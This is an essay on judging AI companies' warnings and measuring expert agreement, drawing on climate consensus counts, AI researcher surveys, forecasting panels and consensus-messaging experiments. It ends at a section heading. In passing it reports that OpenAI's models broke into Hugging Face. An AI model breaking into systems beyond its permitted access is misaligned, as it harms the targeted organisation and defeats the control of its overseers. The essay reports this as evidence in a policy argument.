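Heads of AI companies have the most complicated motives, and people have argued about them since at least 2023, when the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* quoted Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker thought it distracted regulators from the harm AI was already doing. Media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signers to people shouting "hold me back!" in a fight they don't intend to have. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said many people in the field had privately worried about AI risk and the statement was a "coming out" for some industry leaders.

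The dispute grew in 2026, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described them as putting safety before growth "even at a cost". ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, asked what the companies had to gain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that by December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, responded by accusing them of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

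Companies that warn about their own products and ask for regulation may be acting out of self-interest. Rules can protect companies that can already afford lawyers and safety teams, and warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is. But the companies may also be sincere, since they could make billions by going faster and would be unlikely to ask governments to stop them unless they were frightened.

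Some invented numbers show how an official might weigh these readings. Suppose a company that would gain from regulation asks for it with probability 0.8 if it judges the risk to be high and 0.6 if it judges it to be low. A company that would lose from regulation asks with probability 0.4 or 0.05. The appeal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 if the company gains and 8 if it loses, taking the official from 10% to 13% or 47%. (This assumes that companies judge the risk correctly, which makes both figures too generous.)

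If she thinks the company is equally likely to gain or lose, the ratio is 0.6/0.325, or about 1.8, and she ends at 17%. The appeal should also make her more suspicious, because companies that stand to gain make such appeals much more often. Her probability that this company stands to gain therefore rises from 50% to 88%. An official who reasons this way can distrust the companies without thinking they are dishonest. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

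Four companies making the same appeal don't solve the problem, because the same rules might suit all four. Several kinds of evidence would help more:

- Who would pay. If investors expect a rule to protect the leading companies, the shares of those that are listed should rise when the rule becomes more likely, and fall if investors expect it to hurt them.
- Whether support survives a change in the rule. The official could propose a version that is equally protective but has no commercial advantage for the companies, such as a limit that applies only to the largest developers. A company that cares about the danger should still support it. One that wanted to burden smaller rivals will find objections.
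- What companies do without a rule. Delaying a profitable model while competitors release theirs costs money, and costs most for a company that thinks the danger imaginary. Refusing to delay proves less, since a frightened company might reasonably think that stopping alone would achieve nothing.
- What they write in private. Forecasts and risk assessments that staff wrote for each other, before any dispute about regulation, had no public to impress.
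- Whether they admit embarrassing things. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face invited blame and legal trouble, so it is better evidence than a general warning about the future. (It is weaker if Hugging Face would have told everyone anyway.)

Companies can't always supply this evidence safely. The most convincing proof that a model is dangerous might be a working demonstration, which would be unsafe to publish. *Decoding Intentions*, a summary of a 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends costly signals as a policy tool but warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

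Both readings can be true. Rushkoff himself thought most of the 2023 signers meant well. A chief executive can be sincerely afraid and also prefer rules that suit her company, so the official might believe the warning and still change the proposed remedy. Even if an appeal is purely self-interested and the company would have made it whatever the risk, the official should return to the 10% she started with, not go below it.

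She should ask the same questions of companies that play down the danger. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported disagreement within the industry over a coordinated slowdown, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. A company that is behind its rivals, or that sells chips to all of them, would probably oppose a slowdown whether the risk was high or low.

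## Measuring expert agreement with surveys, literature counts and assessment reports

The official could look for a measurement that includes the people who disagree, instead of guessing at signers' motives. Climate researchers have counted published papers, AI researchers have answered questionnaires, and governments have appointed panels to review the evidence. Some of these methods can also show how probable experts think a danger is and whether their views are changing.

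### Where the 97% came from

The most famous measurement, the "97%" of climate science, comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues collected 11,944 abstracts of papers published between 1991 and 2011 on "global climate change" or "global warming". Without seeing who had written each abstract, two volunteers rated whether it endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, rejected it, was uncertain or took no position.

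| Rating | Share of all abstracts | Share of those taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 66.4% | |

The 97.1% describes only the third of abstracts that took a position, and some critics said the paper should have reported 32.6%, the share of all abstracts that endorsed human-caused warming. Cook and colleagues answered that scientists rarely use a short abstract to state something their readers already accept. Someone writing about alpine beetles doesn't need to explain why the climate is warming, just as an astronomer doesn't need to mention that the Earth orbits the Sun.

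They partly tested this by asking 8,547 authors to rate their own full papers, and 1,200 replied. By the authors' ratings, only 35.5% of the papers took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. So many of the papers took a position that their abstracts didn't state. The result also eases the worry that the raters, who were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate denial, may have leaned towards one answer. But only one author in seven replied, and those who did may not be typical.

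A better objection is that the raters defined endorsement loosely. About three quarters of the endorsements were implicit, such as an abstract on cutting emissions to limit warming. Only 64 abstracts said that humans had caused more than half of the warming. The count is strong evidence that few climate papers dispute the human influence. It is weaker evidence that nearly all the authors think humans caused most of the warming, and it does not show how dangerous they think the warming is.

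In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), the economist Richard Tol complained that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters, had left many abstracts unaccounted for, and had not explained how it kept the ratings independent. These were fair criticisms, since the two raters initially disagreed about endorsement on a third of the abstracts. Tol had earlier corrected for rating errors and estimated the consensus at 91%. Cook and colleagues replied that his correction implied about 300 extra abstracts rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody had found. Tol disputed how the consensus was measured, but saw very little reason to doubt that it was correct.

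Other counts gave different percentages. According to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, the historian Naomi Oreskes looked at 928 abstracts in 2004 and found that 75% supported the consensus and none rejected it. The geologist James Powell went through more than 54,000 articles and put the agreement above 99.9%. In 2021 Mark Lynas and two colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 of the 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical.

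Most of the gap between 97% and 99.9% comes from how the researchers treated papers that took no position. Powell counted any paper that didn't reject the consensus as accepting it, Cook's team excluded abstracts that took no position, and the critics who preferred 32.6% counted those abstracts as failing to endorse it. The official had the same difficulty with people who didn't sign. Counting papers also isn't the same as counting experts, since one prolific author can supply thirty papers, and many of them may use the same temperature records.

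### Using signatures to classify scientists

In 2010, William Anderegg, Jim Prall and two colleagues compiled a list of 1,372 climate researchers from the contributors to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the signers of public letters for and against its conclusions. They ranked the researchers by the number of climate papers each had published. Those unconvinced by the IPCC's conclusions made up about a third of the full list, but only 2% of the top 50 and 2.5% of the top 200. About 80% of the unconvinced had published fewer than 20 climate papers, compared with less than 10% of the convinced.

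Unlike the Oregon Petition, this analysis connects each name to a publication record. It still leaves out every climate researcher who neither signed a letter nor worked on an IPCC report. Signatures were also a rough way to classify people, since someone who signed a letter against a particular treaty may have accepted most of the science. Publication counts may favor the majority if its members review one another's papers. That might explain a gap of a few percentage points, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from a third to a fortieth.

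### Asking for a probability

Few machine-learning papers take a position on human extinction, so researchers have to ask AI scientists for their views on it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, give the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%.

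Half of the respondents therefore answered 5% or less, and a minority gave figures high enough to triple the average. Everyone except those who answered near zero could have sincerely signed the 2023 extinction statement. An official who thinks each respondent is equally likely to have the right number should use the mean. The median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried respondents are, and would stay the same if everyone above 5% switched to 90%. However, a few careless answers of 99% can raise the mean.

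People don't seem to have settled on these probabilities before they are asked. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%, although this is only one way the broader event could happen. Members of the public were far less consistent in a 2023 experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting. They gave a median of 5% when asked for the risk of human extinction as a percentage. When the researchers asked for odds instead, and showed them the odds of some other rare events, the median was about one in 15 million.

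Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it, and that asking researchers for predictions assumes they have privileged insight into the future. In their own survey, in June and July 2024, they asked 4,260 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits were at least as large as its risks.

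The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already a problem. The answers were also scattered over about fifty categories, and even the most common category got only a tenth of them. Still, a figure as low as 3% should make an official doubt that the average AI researcher thinks about extinction as much as the signed statements suggest. But an official deciding whether to prepare for a rare disaster needs a probability, which a list of top worries doesn't provide.

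### Newer figures from a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since the summer of 2025. It regularly puts questions to computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have strong records of accurate prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a wave from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within five years, first if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and then if it progresses rapidly. The median expert answered:

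| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% from 2023. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is more probable than extinction, but the panel's question leaves out a future in which AI takes control and most people survive.

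Asking experts about separate scenarios shows the official where some of their disagreement may come from. Two experts who say 2% and 10% may agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be but disagree about how soon it will arrive. She can look for evidence on the pace of progress, whereas nobody can test the catastrophe itself. The median expert gave a 62% chance to a less extreme outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

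Surveying a fixed panel more than once also measures how much its members' views change, whereas comparing two signed statements shows only a change in the number of names. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers of 264 people who were asked twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact on society by 2040. On the scale used, level 7 is the technology of its decade and level 8 is the technology of its century. The average expert moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264, 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

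Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked quickly. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluator METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the progress the experts had expected over about eight months had therefore happened before the survey closed. If they also underestimate the speed of change on the larger questions, the rapid column above deserves more of the official's attention.

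A median doesn't show how unsure each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Replacing one group of experts with another therefore wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

Answers to survey questions about policy, like signatures on a call for a pause, are partly judgments about remedies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

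### Who answers

Most experts ignore questionnaires too, and paying them doesn't necessarily help. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, offered $50 for ten minutes' work and got 120 participants from 8,000 emails. In the table, the 2009 climate survey was sent to Earth scientists by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, and the survey by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, went mainly to authors at a large machine-learning conference.

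| Survey | Invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman | 10,257 | 3,146 | 31% |
| Grace and colleagues | about 18,500 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 8,000 | 120 | 1.5% |

(O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, and analysed only the completed answers with consent.)

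A low response rate does damage if people's opinions affect whether they answer. The arithmetic is the same as for belief updating:

odds among respondents = odds among all experts × (response rate of the worried / response rate of the others)

According to Field, roughly 40% of the 2023 respondents gave AI catastrophe more than a 10% chance, which is odds of 2 to 3. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer, the true odds are 1 to 3, a share of 25%. If they were half as likely, the true share is 57%. The official's decision might be the same at either figure. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they couldn't compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

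A signed list doesn't allow the same correction, because the "response rate" of the unworried is zero whatever their number.

Kestin and Soares show how much a self-selected group can differ from the people it seems to represent. They polled the audience before and after Soares's March 2026 talk at Harvard on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median listener put the risk in the 40–60% range, assuming AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares also turned the Center for AI Safety's signed statement on extinction into a survey question by asking whether people agreed with it. Of the 89 people who completed both polls, 93% agreed before the talk. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of US voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Several hundred signatures could have come from any of these groups, so a signature count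 doesn't measure how widely a group agrees.

### Who counts as an expert

In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, 82% of all the Earth scientists thought human activity was a significant cause of changing temperatures. Among the 77 who specialised in climate and mostly published on it, 75 agreed, which is another source of the "97%". That is a small group, but agreement rose steadily with expertise, as one would expect if the people who knew the evidence best found it persuasive.

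For AI it isn't obvious who the specialists are. Field asked 111 people whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers know the arguments best, but most of them probably took up the subject because they were already worried. Only about ten of them took the survey, and they came largely from a single fellowship programme.

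Field's main finding is that certain beliefs tend to occur together. People who thought future AI would be a tool without its own goals also tended to think humans could always switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Others expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophe seriously. Because many of the answers follow from the same assumption, the official might learn more from how respondents divide between these two views than from their separate answers.

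The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the field's concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining the concepts should come first. That may be right, but the survey can't show that reading about the concepts made anyone worried, since worried people have more reason to read about them. Also, 77% of all respondents already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

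Forecasting skill is a different qualification from knowledge of AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. This is a reason not to dismiss superforecasters just because they don't build AI, though it doesn't show that either group can forecast a catastrophe in 2100.

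### A standing poll for legislators

Most of these surveys happened because a researcher got funding for one. Debra Javeline, a political scientist at Notre Dame, wants them done more regularly. She complains in *How Policymakers Can Get a Rigorous Assessment of Scientific Opinion* (2013) that legislators cite whichever scientists support what they already wanted, and that even conscientious legislators have no rule for deciding whose testimony best represents a field.

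Javeline proposes that researchers define the relevant experts by an objective rule, list them, survey all of them or a sample, and repeat the survey as evidence accumulates. Legislators would then see minority views and whether they grow or shrink. She would use surveys for young fields, where little has been published, and rely more on published papers in mature ones. She and her colleagues tried the method on "managed relocation", the proposal to move endangered species to places that will suit them in a warmer climate. They surveyed 2,329 biologists who had published in the top quarter of ecology journals over five years. The biologists gave opinions on whether the practice should be legal and on the circumstances in which it might work. A petition for or against it would have left out those circumstances.

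For years, the University of Chicago's Clark Center has regularly put a policy claim to a fixed panel of prominent economists. It publishes each member's name, answer and confidence, along with the names of those who didn't answer. This provides most of the information missing from the petitions discussed earlier. However, the organisers still choose the members, and a few dozen professors at leading departments may have had much of the same training.

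The philosopher Peter Vickers of Durham University has tried to survey science as a whole. In June 2023 he and his collaborators asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. A local colleague sent each invitation, and the survey was a single statement that took about ten seconds to answer. They got 6,807 answers, a response rate of 34%, which is much higher than the AI surveys got. But a legislator can't learn much about a complicated risk from responses to one statement.

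### Stated confidence

The IPCC's assessment reports express certainty on two scales. One rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. The other uses fixed phrases where a probability can be given: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%.

Because the phrases have definitions, the official can compare reports. The IPCC judged it likely in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most recent warming, very likely in 2007 that human emissions had, and extremely likely in 2013 that human influence was the dominant cause. The minimum odds rose from about 2 to 1, to 9 to 1, to 19 to 1. But the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people read "very likely" as much less than 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

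The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than a hundred experts help to write, is modelled partly on the IPCC's reports, but it mostly describes disagreement in words. The first edition, published in January 2025, said that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. Policymakers can't tell from this how many experts hold each opinion.

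By the second edition, in February 2026, the authors thought that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The Hugging Face break-in five months later wasn't a loss of control as the report defines it, but it would surely have changed that chapter. Reports like this take a year to write and can be out of date within months.

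### What experts leave out in order to agree

In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the search for consensus hides the outcomes that matter most. Their main example was sea level. The IPCC had just projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future speeding up of the ice flowing from Greenland and Antarctica, the process that could cause the worst flooding, because experts understood it least and had no models of it they trusted.

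Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC's scientific assessment, and several other authors replied that they had stated openly in the 2007 summary that larger rises could not be excluded, and that understanding was too limited to give an upper bound. The warning was there, but a coastal engineer who needed a number would have found only 59 centimetres. The IPCC seemed to concede the point in 2021, when it gave a likely range of 63 centimetres to 1.01 metres for very high emissions and added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

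A shared phrase can hide large disagreements among experts. Suppose nine out of ten experts put the chance of some disaster at 1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. They could all accept "at most 30%", but that would be of little use, so they agree on "very unlikely", which nine of them believe. The average of their estimates is 3.9%, almost four times the majority's estimate. An official who plans for 1% ignores the tenth expert. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the official would estimate the expected loss at $10 billion instead of $39 billion.

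The tenth expert may be wrong, and a report that gave every outlier full weight would be useless in another way. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted report writers to describe such possibilities alongside the consensus and explain why they disagreed. An anonymous survey of the same ten people would at least have recorded the 30% estimate.

| Instrument | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
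| Signed statement | Which named people will endorse a text | Dissent, probabilities and usually the number of people asked |
| Literature count | How often published papers accept or dispute a claim, year by year | What silent authors think, and how dangerous anyone thinks the risk is |
| One-off expert survey | The share who disagree and the spread of probabilities | The views of those who didn't answer, and how far the wording shaped the rest |
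| Repeated panel | How the same people change their minds, and how accurate they have been | The views of experts whom the organisers didn't choose |
| Assessment report | The evidence for each finding and the authors' joint confidence in it | How many authors disagreed, extreme outcomes they couldn't agree on, and anything since publication |

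## Experiments on the climate consensus message

Cook and colleagues' count of abstracts let campaigners say in one sentence that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Psychologists have since shown versions of that sentence to tens of thousands of people and measured their beliefs afterwards. The sentence includes a percentage, which most signed statements lack, so readers should learn from it more easily than from an open letter. The experiments therefore show roughly how much news of expert agreement changes people's beliefs under fairly good conditions.

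### The gateway belief model

The theory behind most of this work is the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed. It describes a chain of effects:

1. A reader learns that 97% of climate scientists agree, and raises her perceived consensus, which is her own estimate of that share.
2. Her higher estimate makes her surer that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and makes her worry more.
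3. Her beliefs and her worry then increase her support for action.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested the whole chain on 1,104 Americans. Participants answered five questions, on scales from 0 to 100, about perceived consensus, the two beliefs, worry and support for action. Ten groups then saw the 97% figure in various forms, such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group read unrelated news. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

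The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points compared with the control group. For the later links, the researchers estimated how changes in one answer went together with changes in another. For every point that someone added to her estimate of the consensus, for example, her belief that climate change is happening rose by 0.12 points. Multiplying along the chain gives the total effect that the model implies:

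| Outcome | Calculation | Implied rise, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 12.8 × 0.12 | 1.5 points |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 12.8 × 0.15 | 1.9 points |
| Worry | 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 | 1.3 points |
| Support for action | 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 | 0.5 points |

So even if every link is causal, a message that raises perceived consensus by 13 points raises support for action by half a point. Van der Linden and colleagues nevertheless called their findings the strongest evidence to date that public understanding of the consensus matters.

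### The dispute over the 2015 data

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people's values affect their reading of evidence, reanalysed the same data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). The original paper had reported that belief in climate change rose by 3.9 points, worry by 4.5 and support for action by 1.7. Kahan pointed out that these averages combined the people who had seen the message with the people who had read about Star Wars, whose answers had also risen.

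Kahan separated the groups and found that support for action rose 2.1 points more among people who saw the message than in the control group, and belief that climate change is happening rose 2.5 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Worry and belief that humans are causing climate change did rise significantly more, but the message accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how people's answers changed.

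Kahan also objected to the causal links in the model. The researchers had randomly assigned only the message, so the experiment could show that the message raises perceived consensus, but the remaining links are correlations. People who raised one answer tended to raise others, perhaps because one belief caused the next or because some people give higher answers to everything the second time.

He was right on both counts, but the data don't show that the message had no effect. If the eleven groups were about equal in size, the control group had only about a hundred people, too few to distinguish a two-point effect from none. Kahan calculated that the results for support were nine times more probable if the message did nothing than if it had an effect, but his method compares "no effect" with a vague alternative that allows for large effects as well as small ones. When "no effect" is compared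 with an effect of exactly 2.1 points, the same results favour the effect by about 3.6 to 1, though this is the most favourable alternative possible because it was chosen to fit the data.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied in the same journal that the message had directly influenced key beliefs and, through them, support for action. Their 2019 replication, *The Gateway Belief Model*, used a much larger sample of 6,301 Americans. Perceived consensus rose, beliefs and worry rose after it, and this time the message also had a direct effect on support for action.

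Kahan had already criticised the idea of rerunning the study with six times as many people, because a huge sample can make a trivial effect statistically significant. That is a good reason to look at an effect's size as well as its significance, but not to avoid large samples, which are the only way to measure small effects.

### Average effects across many experiments

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading a consensus message once raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. These effects mean that the average reader of the message gives a higher estimate of the consensus than about 71% of people who didn't read it, and believes the claim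 more strongly than about 55% of them.

By a standard conversion, the second effect, 0.12 standard deviations, corresponds to multiplying the odds that someone accepts the claim by about 1.24, which is 0.3 bits. One signature in the ten-expert example was worth more, at 1.22 bits, than this news of agreement across a whole profession. But the Americans in the 2015 experiment already thought that 67% of climate scientists agreed, so their beliefs already reflected much of the evidence.

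Readers also don't fully accept the figure. In a 2013 Australian experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, people who were told that 97 out of 100 climate experts agreed raised their estimates from 67% to only 88%. Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues (2018), in *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels*, suggest two reasons. Readers have to trust whoever counted the scientists as well as the scientists themselves. And people choosing between gambles tend to give small stated probabilities too much weight, so readers may do the same with the 3% who disagree. To avoid both problems, the researchers showed some participants ten sets of ten silhouettes, each representing an expert who agreed or disagreed. One of their two experiments gave the idea some support.

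There is less agreement about whether consensus messages increase support for policies. One meta-analysis found that climate messages of various kinds had no effect on policy support. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies of the full chain, with 12,975 participants, and found significant increases in every outcome, including support for public action. Van der Linden was a co-author. Combining studies makes a small effect easier to detect, but it doesn't answer Kahan's objection that the later links are correlations.

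Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from their small size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group. For an effect of 0.05, it needs about 6,300. Most experiments are far smaller, so some will show a significant change in beliefs and others won't, even if the true effect is the same in all.

### News articles, repeated questions and fading

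People rarely see the 97% figure on its own, so Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, put it in a news story about climate change making beer more expensive. They randomly assigned 1,048 Americans to four groups. One read the story, one read the same story with two sentences on the consensus near the end, one read only the consensus statement, and a control group answered the questions before reading anything.

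| Group | Perceived consensus | Support for action, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 80.9% | 5.34 |
| Beer story | 80.9% | 5.52 |
| Beer story with the consensus | 84.6% | 5.52 |
| Consensus statement alone | 86.1% | 5.37 |

The two sentences raised perceived consensus almost as much as the bare statement did. Neither version changed beliefs about climate change, expectations of personal harm or support for action. But with about 260 people per group, the experiment would probably have missed an effect of 0.12. Rode and colleagues mention this possibility. Their participants also had to stay on the article for at least a minute, whereas many real readers would have left before reaching the paragraph about scientists.

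Asking people for their opinions beforehand can also change how they respond to the message. Someone who has just said that 60% of scientists agree may feel obliged to raise her estimate when she sees 97%, or may stick to her first answer to seem consistent. Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart examined in 2021 whether such a pretest could help explain inconsistent findings among people of different politics. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, an experiment on medicinal cannabis, did find signs that the pretest altered the effect of the message. In all three conditions, people agreed less that cannabis is an effective treatment when they answered again. Because this happened whatever they had read, the repeated question probably caused it.

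The 2015 experiment was vulnerable to this problem because everyone answered every question twice. A control group shows how much answers change without the message, but not whether the message works differently on people who have just committed themselves to an answer. Asking only half the participants beforehand and everyone afterwards would show this.

Effects on belief can also fade. Kahan reports that in a 2016 study by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov, a consensus message immediately raised Americans' estimates of the probability that humans are causing climate change, but not their support for climate policies. Six months later, their estimates no longer differed significantly from those they gave before the message. Other researchers have still detected effects on perceived consensus days and weeks after a message.

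A reader who follows Bayes' rule should drift back toward her earlier estimate only if she meets opposing evidence. People who do drift back have either forgotten the consensus figure or heard it disputed. The same may happen to an official who reads one warning and makes a decision a year later, unless she wrote down her estimate when she read it.

Kahan had made a related argument in 2015, that laboratory effects didn't carry over to the real world. Between 2003 and 2013, six studies measured a high level of agreement among climate scientists, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* reached a large audience, yet American opinion didn't move towards the scientists. Harris and colleagues reply that belief in human-caused warming has risen since 2010. Neither trend is strong evidence about the message's effect, because many other things influenced opinion over those years.

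### The chain in reverse

If perceiving a high consensus strengthens belief, a message that lowers that perception should weaken belief. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The gateway (mis)belief model* by reanalysing two earlier experiments in which Americans saw the Oregon Petition's 31,487 signatures.

The larger experiment compared 392 people who saw the petition's website with 363 who solved a word puzzle. Afterwards, the first group estimated the scientific consensus at 63%, and the second group estimated it at 72%. The petition also lowered both climate beliefs, worry, and support for action. Support for action fell from 5.44 to 5.24 on a seven-point scale. In the smaller experiment, all 207 participants had read the 97% message a week earlier. The petition still lowered their perceived consensus by about seven percentage points and made them less sure that climate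 change is happening, but had no significant effect on their other answers.

These results don't fit the original chain very well. In the larger experiment, only about a third of the petition's effect on support came through perceived consensus, beliefs and worry. The rest was direct, perhaps because the website offered other reasons to doubt climate policy or made opposing it seem more respectable. Many of the chain's individual links were also too weak to detect.

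The petition lowered perceived consensus by nine points, which matters to the official because it should have taught readers almost nothing about expert opinion. The 97% message, which summarised a real measurement, had raised perceived consensus by 13 points in the 2015 experiment. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), the original report of the larger experiment, found that the petition largely cancelled the consensus message when people saw both.

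### The test in 27 countries

Most of this evidence came from the United States, where unusually many people doubt human-caused climate change. Two German studies, by Robin Tschötschel and colleagues in 2021 and by Nadia Said and colleagues in 2022, found that the message made people's estimates of the consensus more accurate but didn't shift their other climate attitudes.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tried the message on 10,527 people on six continents. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another read this and also that 88% agree climate change is a crisis, a figure from a survey of IPCC authors. A control group read neither. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios comparing a positive effect with no effect:

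| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations | Likelihood ratio for a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | 2 trillion |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 26 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 0.10 | 468 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 5 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The likelihood ratio of 468 is strong evidence that the message strengthens belief in human causation, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, which is small. The average reader of the message believed in human causation more strongly than about 54% of the control group did.

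The last row is only very weak evidence that the message doesn't affect support for action, though it is often reported as showing this. Given the ratio of 0.62, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the message increases support should lower that to 38%. The effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.03 to 0.08. A rise of 0.05, the same as the effect on worry, fits the data quite well, but it would be too small to matter much to a politician.

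The effects on beliefs, worry and support hardly varied between countries. People who trusted climate scientists less changed their estimates of the consensus more, because their initial estimates were further from 97%.

The samples were far from representative. The researchers recruited participants largely through social media, 68% had a university degree, and only nine were from Lebanon. Before seeing any message, participants estimated the consensus at 85% on average, so their estimates had less room to rise than those of the Americans in 2015. A less educated sample might have responded more to the message.

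### Why the crisis figure added nothing

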